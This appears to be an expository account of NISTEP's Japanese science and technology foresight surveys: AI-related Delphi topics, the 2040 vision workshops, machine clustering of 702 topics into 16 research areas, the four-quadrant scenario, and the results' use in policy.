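NISTEP ran its next expert survey in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed public expectations of AI. An outline from NISTEP (2024) lists 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055. The ICT field became "AI, ICT, analytics and services", and a new eighth field covered social issues that cut across the others. The Delphi report appeared in May 2025. In *第12回科学技術予測調査*, 黒木 (2025) explains that the exercise kept the four-part design but added a social viewpoint to every part.

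It also had a broader source of early signs, because NISTEP had asked its expert network three times between 2020 and 2023 which technologies deserved attention. From the second round on, NISTEP separately collected technologies whose feasibility was still unknown but whose effects could be large. The three rounds produced more than 2,300 answers, and AI attracted interest from many fields outside computer science.

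岸本 and 富澤 searched every survey for topics that named AI. They found 14 in 1992, none in 2010, six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the 12th survey. They link the two peaks to earlier and current AI booms, which the surveys reflect late because panels choose topics several years before publication. The search misses some of the most relevant items, such as the 2019 topics on dialogue, generation and extracting information from text, which do not contain the term "AI".

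The new topics filled several gaps in the 2019 list. They include general AI that performs at least as well as specialists, AI that can explain its judgements, and measures to deal with a "singularity", meaning the creation of AI that surpasses humans. They also include AI that forms and tests scientific hypotheses, personal AI that acts as a doctor, tutor or secretary, and preventing the spread of false information.

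On a scale from 0 to 100, 岸本 and 富澤 list importance scores of 79 for general AI, 78 for the singularity measures, 76 for explainable AI and 85 for false information. Two AI topics shared the highest score, 86: drafting and comparing designs for infrastructure, and using AI to create jobs and halve working hours. The 2019 topic about 30% of people not working had scored 62 on the same scale, but it describes a different outcome from the new topic on jobs, so the gap between their scores does not measure a change in opinion. The panels had, however, replaced a description of people without work with a goal that policymakers could pursue.

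The importance score for the topic on consensus between machines and humans rose from 74 to 79, and the score for the topic combining AI programming with one-stop access to open-source software rose from 78 to 82. These small rises are weak evidence about attitudes to AI, because importance scores had been rising gradually more generally.

AI also has a larger part in the final report, which NISTEP published in March 2026. According to 客観日本's *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (2026), the report treats AI and robots as partners that people will live with. One proposal is to use them without automating everything, deliberately leaving some tasks incomplete so that people keep their creativity and curiosity. Yet none of the five topics that experts rated most important was primarily about AI. Recycling materials in battery production came first, three topics concerned floods or weather, and one concerned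 keeping intruders out of control systems.

More than 4,700 experts took part in the new Delphi survey, which again asked when topics would be realized. The comparison by 岸本 and 富澤 covers only importance, not forecast dates, so it cannot show whether experts forecast earlier dates after 2022.

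## Workshop visions, machine clustering and the 2040 scenario

The visioning part of the exercise began more than a year before the expert survey. In January 2018, NISTEP asked about 100 people from universities, companies and government to describe the Japan they would like to see in 2040. The group included younger researchers and specialists in the humanities and social sciences.

According to NISTEP's full report, the participants worked in ten groups. After reviewing material from the trend scan, they discussed what a desirable Japan would be like, then charted their ideas by how feasible they were and how much they depended on science and technology. Each group summed up its ideas in five visions, for a total of 50. The public had little part in this stage, and for its next exercise NISTEP planned to survey them about the future they wanted.

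Earlier international and regional workshops supplied some of the background. At the international workshop in late 2017, participants discussed trends that the overseas participants had reported in advance. They expected a growing world population, limits on food and energy, and a shift of the world's centre towards Asia and Africa. They hoped for progress on climate change and in medicine, but feared a wider gap between winners and losers.

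The six regional workshops took place between 2016 and 2018, each with about 30 people from local companies, universities, governments and banks, along with residents. Total attendance was about 340, including a general session in Tokyo and workshops with learned societies. Participants imagined technology removing the disadvantages of living far from a city, and people leading less hurried lives in loosely knit communities. NISTEP's 2017 report on the regional work concerns an ageing, low-carbon society in 2035, so some of this material had its own theme and target year.

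### Fifty visions and four values

NISTEP drew four values from the 50 visions and gave them English names:

- **Humanity:** people rethink what makes them human and value their ties with one another, while living alongside AI and robots.
- **Inclusion:** different kinds of people and machines connect and make use of their particular strengths.
- **Sustainability:** society copes with limits on energy and food and with global environmental problems.
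- **Curiosity:** people are free to explore.

The visions are spread unevenly across these values: humanity has 24, sustainability 12, inclusion 11 and curiosity 3. Three visions appear under two headings and are counted here only under the first. The curiosity visions concern new places to live, work or find resources, such as the Moon and the open ocean. None is about understanding nature for its own sake, although curiosity is the value closest to basic research.

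Some visions also contradict each other. In the "super-robot society", nobody can tell robots from people by appearance or inner life, and robots have human rights. The "super-organism society" gives AI a recognised status but keeps humans above it. In the "wild society", people live in harmony with nature and prize walking and thinking for themselves. In the "Edo bathhouse society", named after the public baths of old Tokyo, neighbours know each other by sight, help each other and share what they have.

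All four of these visions fall under the heading "humanity". NISTEP acknowledges that equality with robots conflicts with a preference for natural human abilities, and that virtual communities conflict with face-to-face ones. It kept all the visions, which preserved the range of opinion. But agreement on "humanity" as a value therefore gives little guidance on policy, since a government that wanted to promote it could fund either human enhancement or a retreat from enhancement.

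The visions also mix hopes with predictions. In one, technology extends people's abilities and gives them new freedom, but wealth concentrates among those who can collect data and turn it into knowledge. Probably not everyone in the group found this concentration of wealth desirable.

### From 702 topics to 16 research areas

Each of the survey's seven panels had worked within one field. NISTEP also wanted to find research areas that crossed fields, because new subjects often emerge at the edges of old ones and social problems rarely fit within one discipline. It therefore regrouped all 702 topics by computer and asked experts to revise the groups.

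Three of the NISTEP researchers involved, Gamo, Koshiba and Omoe (2019), describe the method in *AI関連技術を活用したクローズアップ科学技術領域の抽出*:

1. The software turned the noun phrases of each topic into a single vector, much as in the scan of trends.
2. It measured the straight-line distance between topics. For vectors *a* and *b* of length one, the square of this distance is 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*), so a short distance means the same as a high cosine in the scan.
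3. It started with every topic in a group of its own and repeatedly merged the two closest groups. The distance between two groups was the distance between their two least similar members.
4. The researchers compared the results at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 groups. They chose 32 because those clusters made sense and were easy to interpret.

Suppose two battery topics that are 0.5 apart have already merged, and a topic on solar cells is 0.8 from one and 1.0 from the other. In the third step, the solar topic's distance from the pair is 1.0, the larger of the two. This rule tends to produce compact clusters, because one poorly matched topic can keep two groups apart.

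The topics suited this treatment because they were short, about 150 Japanese characters on average, and similar in form. But the software discarded verbs and word order, so a topic on using robots to protect crops would look much like one on protecting crop robots from thieves.

NISTEP staff then examined the 32 clusters by eye before the seven panel chairs met to discuss them. The experts merged similar clusters and followed four guidelines. They looked mainly for areas with about ten or more topics from at least two fields, but also considered areas of similar size from one or two fields. Each area had to matter for solving scientific or social problems, and the set had to be balanced. The result was eight "close-up" areas with the potential to cross fields and eight centred on particular fields.

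| Areas that could cross fields | Topics | Areas centred on particular fields | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving social problems amid social and economic change | 152 | Distributing and using data | 21 |
| Monitoring and engineering the body for precision medicine | 53 | Robots that support and extend human activity | 12 |
| Analysis of atoms and molecules | 89 | Communications and cryptography | 20 |
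| New materials and manufacturing systems | 87 | Preventing human error in transport | 8 |
| Electronic and quantum devices | 19 | Preventing and treating disease throughout life | 29 |
| Monitoring the Earth and its resources | 70 | Farming, forestry and fisheries in harmony with ecosystems | 40 |
| Circular economy | 52 | Energy for a sustainable society | 15 |
| Observing and predicting natural disasters | 22 | Origins of the universe and humanity | 8 |

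The largest area, on solving social problems, shows how the two stages worked together. It combines topics in which the word "society" was common with two sets in which "system" was common, one about information and the other about energy and infrastructure. The area contains 152 topics from several fields.

The experts gave the area its name, a description and ten representative topics. Six come from ICT, including a system to estimate the social and economic effects of regulation and a way to simulate a service before introducing it. The other four are an insurance card that stores medical and genetic records, faster crop breeding with AI, real-time warnings of dangerous heat, and digital monitoring of infrastructure. According to the final English description, the area is about understanding and controlling complex social phenomena by modelling them. This description fits the regulation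 system well but barely fits crop breeding, which resembles the other topics mainly in its use of AI and large amounts of data.

Machine clustering brought together topics that the panels had kept apart. The experts decided which groups belonged together, what purpose they shared and which topics best represented them. NISTEP refers only to "potential" for crossing fields, because similar wording doesn't prove that researchers in two fields have anything to offer each other. Gamo and colleagues do not compare their areas with any that the chairs might have drawn up without the clustering, so it is hard to tell how much it added.

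The exercise was also less selective than the term "close-up" suggests. The 16 areas contain 697 topics, so if no topic appears twice, only five of the 702 were left out. The areas are a useful new way to sort the list, but a ministry looking for priorities would still have to choose among the areas.

The experts treated AI mainly as a tool for other subjects, and none of the 16 areas is about AI itself. They listed natural dialogue under robots, and extracting information from text and judging the reliability of online information under data.

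Gamo and colleagues compared forecast dates within each area. For the ten main topics on social problems, the median dates for use in Japan fall within four years of each other, and the latest is 2033. Those for the circular economy span 13 years and run to 2044, which the researchers take as a reason for sustained funding. These ranges depend heavily on which ten topics the experts picked. Experts also disagreed about single topics, with the middle half of their answers typically spanning eight to twelve years.

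### The conceptual scenario

The last part of the exercise linked the visions to the topics. NISTEP held a workshop on this with 22 people, including participants from the vision workshop and members of the topic panels.

NISTEP had sorted the 50 visions along two axes. One ran from intangible to tangible, because NISTEP expected the virtual world to become more prominent as Society 5.0 advanced. The other ran from the individual to society, reflecting the four values, of which humanity and curiosity mainly concern individuals, while inclusion and sustainability mainly concern society. Each of the four quadrants became a description of life in 2040. The examples and risks below come from NISTEP's slides, which also give the survey's median dates for realization in the laboratory and in society.

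| Quadrant | Japan in 2040 | Example of a relevant topic | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intangible, individual | People from many cultures live and work in scattered places but form communities around shared values | Media that record and share a person's experiences and state of mind (2030/2033) | Communities close themselves off from each other |
| Intangible, society | People and robots share data, goods and skills; loose groups take over some roles of the family | Sharing control of a distant person's or robot's body (2030/2033) | Skilled trades disappear or stop developing |
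| Tangible, individual | Medicine and digital aids extend people's abilities, so that anyone can become a master | Automatic archiving of master craftspeople's unspoken knowledge (2026/2029) | Altering the body conflicts with human dignity |
| Tangible, society | Sensors and data help to meet individual needs while saving resources and preparing for disasters | 3D printing as productive as mass production (2027/2030) | Loss of privacy; efficiency at the expense of spare capacity |

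NISTEP summed up the whole as a flexible society built on the *saikō* of humanity, a pun on the Japanese words for "revival" and "rethinking".

The workshop used both backcasting and forecasting. Akaike and Yokoo report that starting from the topics led to ideas that had little to do with solving problems, such as new forms of entertainment. This is some evidence that using both methods helped.

NISTEP's four descriptions are overlapping views of a single desirable Japan, whereas "scenario" often means one of several alternative futures that could follow from different events. They therefore can't show what would happen if, for example, the economy shrank or the public rejected sensors in the home. They also carry over some of the disagreements between the visions. For example, master craftspeople become more valuable in one quadrant because robots can't replace them, while in another, digital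 archives allow everyone to become a master.

NISTEP asked seven outside specialists in fields such as law, economics and information security to comment on the risks. They raised questions that the scenario leaves open, including who would gain from enhancing the body and mind, and what it means to decide for oneself when data steers behaviour. The second question applies to the fourth quadrant, in which people make good choices without being aware of it.

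### What the 470 links show

The scenario links 470 of the 702 topics to the desired society, and the share varies greatly by field. NISTEP's text omits the figure for materials, so the one in the table is calculated from the total.

| Field | Topics linked | Average importance in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, food, biotechnology | 96% | 0.74 |
| Environment, resources, energy | 91% | 0.73 |
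| Health, medicine, life sciences | 89% | 0.89 |
| ICT, analytics, services | 67% | 0.86 |
| Materials, devices, processes | about 51% | 0.90 |
| Cities, civil engineering, transport | 43% | 0.94 |
| Space, oceans, earth, basic science | 31% | 0.87 |

A field with few links isn't necessarily unimportant. The two fields with the most links have the lowest importance scores, and the field with the highest importance score has the second-lowest share of links. Both parts of the exercise were about what Japan would need for a desirable society, so different goals alone can't explain the contrast.

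Much of it probably comes from the method. NISTEP describes the 470 as topics from which it expects a direct contribution to society. Akaike and Yokoo found that the matching tended to miss enabling research such as ICT, materials and measurement. For example, one topic in the space field is satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. This would help cars drive themselves and allow farms to run without workers, but someone who starts from a vision of automated farming will think of robots long before satellites.

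This explanation works less well for cities and transport, where inspecting bridges and mapping hazards help residents quite directly. People imagining a new society may take such safety for granted. Some topics in basic science, such as the nature of dark energy, have little to do with how people will live in 2040. That is not an argument against funding them, because the scenario was not designed to measure the value of knowledge for its own sake.

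NISTEP acknowledges two limits. It took social conditions as given, so the scenario needs further work on matters such as the economy and social security. The links only list relevant technologies, without showing which topics depend on which, what each would cost or who should act first. A better test of relevance would trace these dependencies, for example by counting a satellite topic as relevant if a farming topic needed it.

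### Use in policy

NISTEP planned to fill part of this gap with more detailed scenarios on particular themes, covering which technologies would shape a new society, where Japan's strengths lay and what each group should do. Its list of reports from the exercise runs to June 2020, almost a year after the first results came out, and includes the conceptual scenario but no themed ones.

NISTEP published a preliminary version of the results on 12 July 2019 and presented it four days later to the basic research subcommittee of MEXT's advisory council. On 8 August it took the results to a meeting of expert members at the Cabinet Office. The steering committee also had close links to government through its chair, Hamaguchi, who led the MEXT council's special committee on overall policy, and its vice-chair, Sudo, who advised the Cabinet Office and oversaw several national research programmes.

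A study of AI in policymaking by the Engineering Academy of Japan (EAJ, 2021) included NISTEP's use of AI-related techniques in the exercise as a case.

This record shows that the people discussing the next Basic Plan had access to the results, but not that the 6th Plan set any priority because of them. The eighth exercise had a more visible effect because the government wanted evidence for choosing between research fields, and the survey supplied ratings it could use. The 11th offered a broad picture of society and 16 areas covering almost every topic, which are harder to turn into a spending decision. In October 2019, while the new plan was still under discussion, Akaike and Yokoo wrote that NISTEP would need to judge how useful its approach was in light of that debate.
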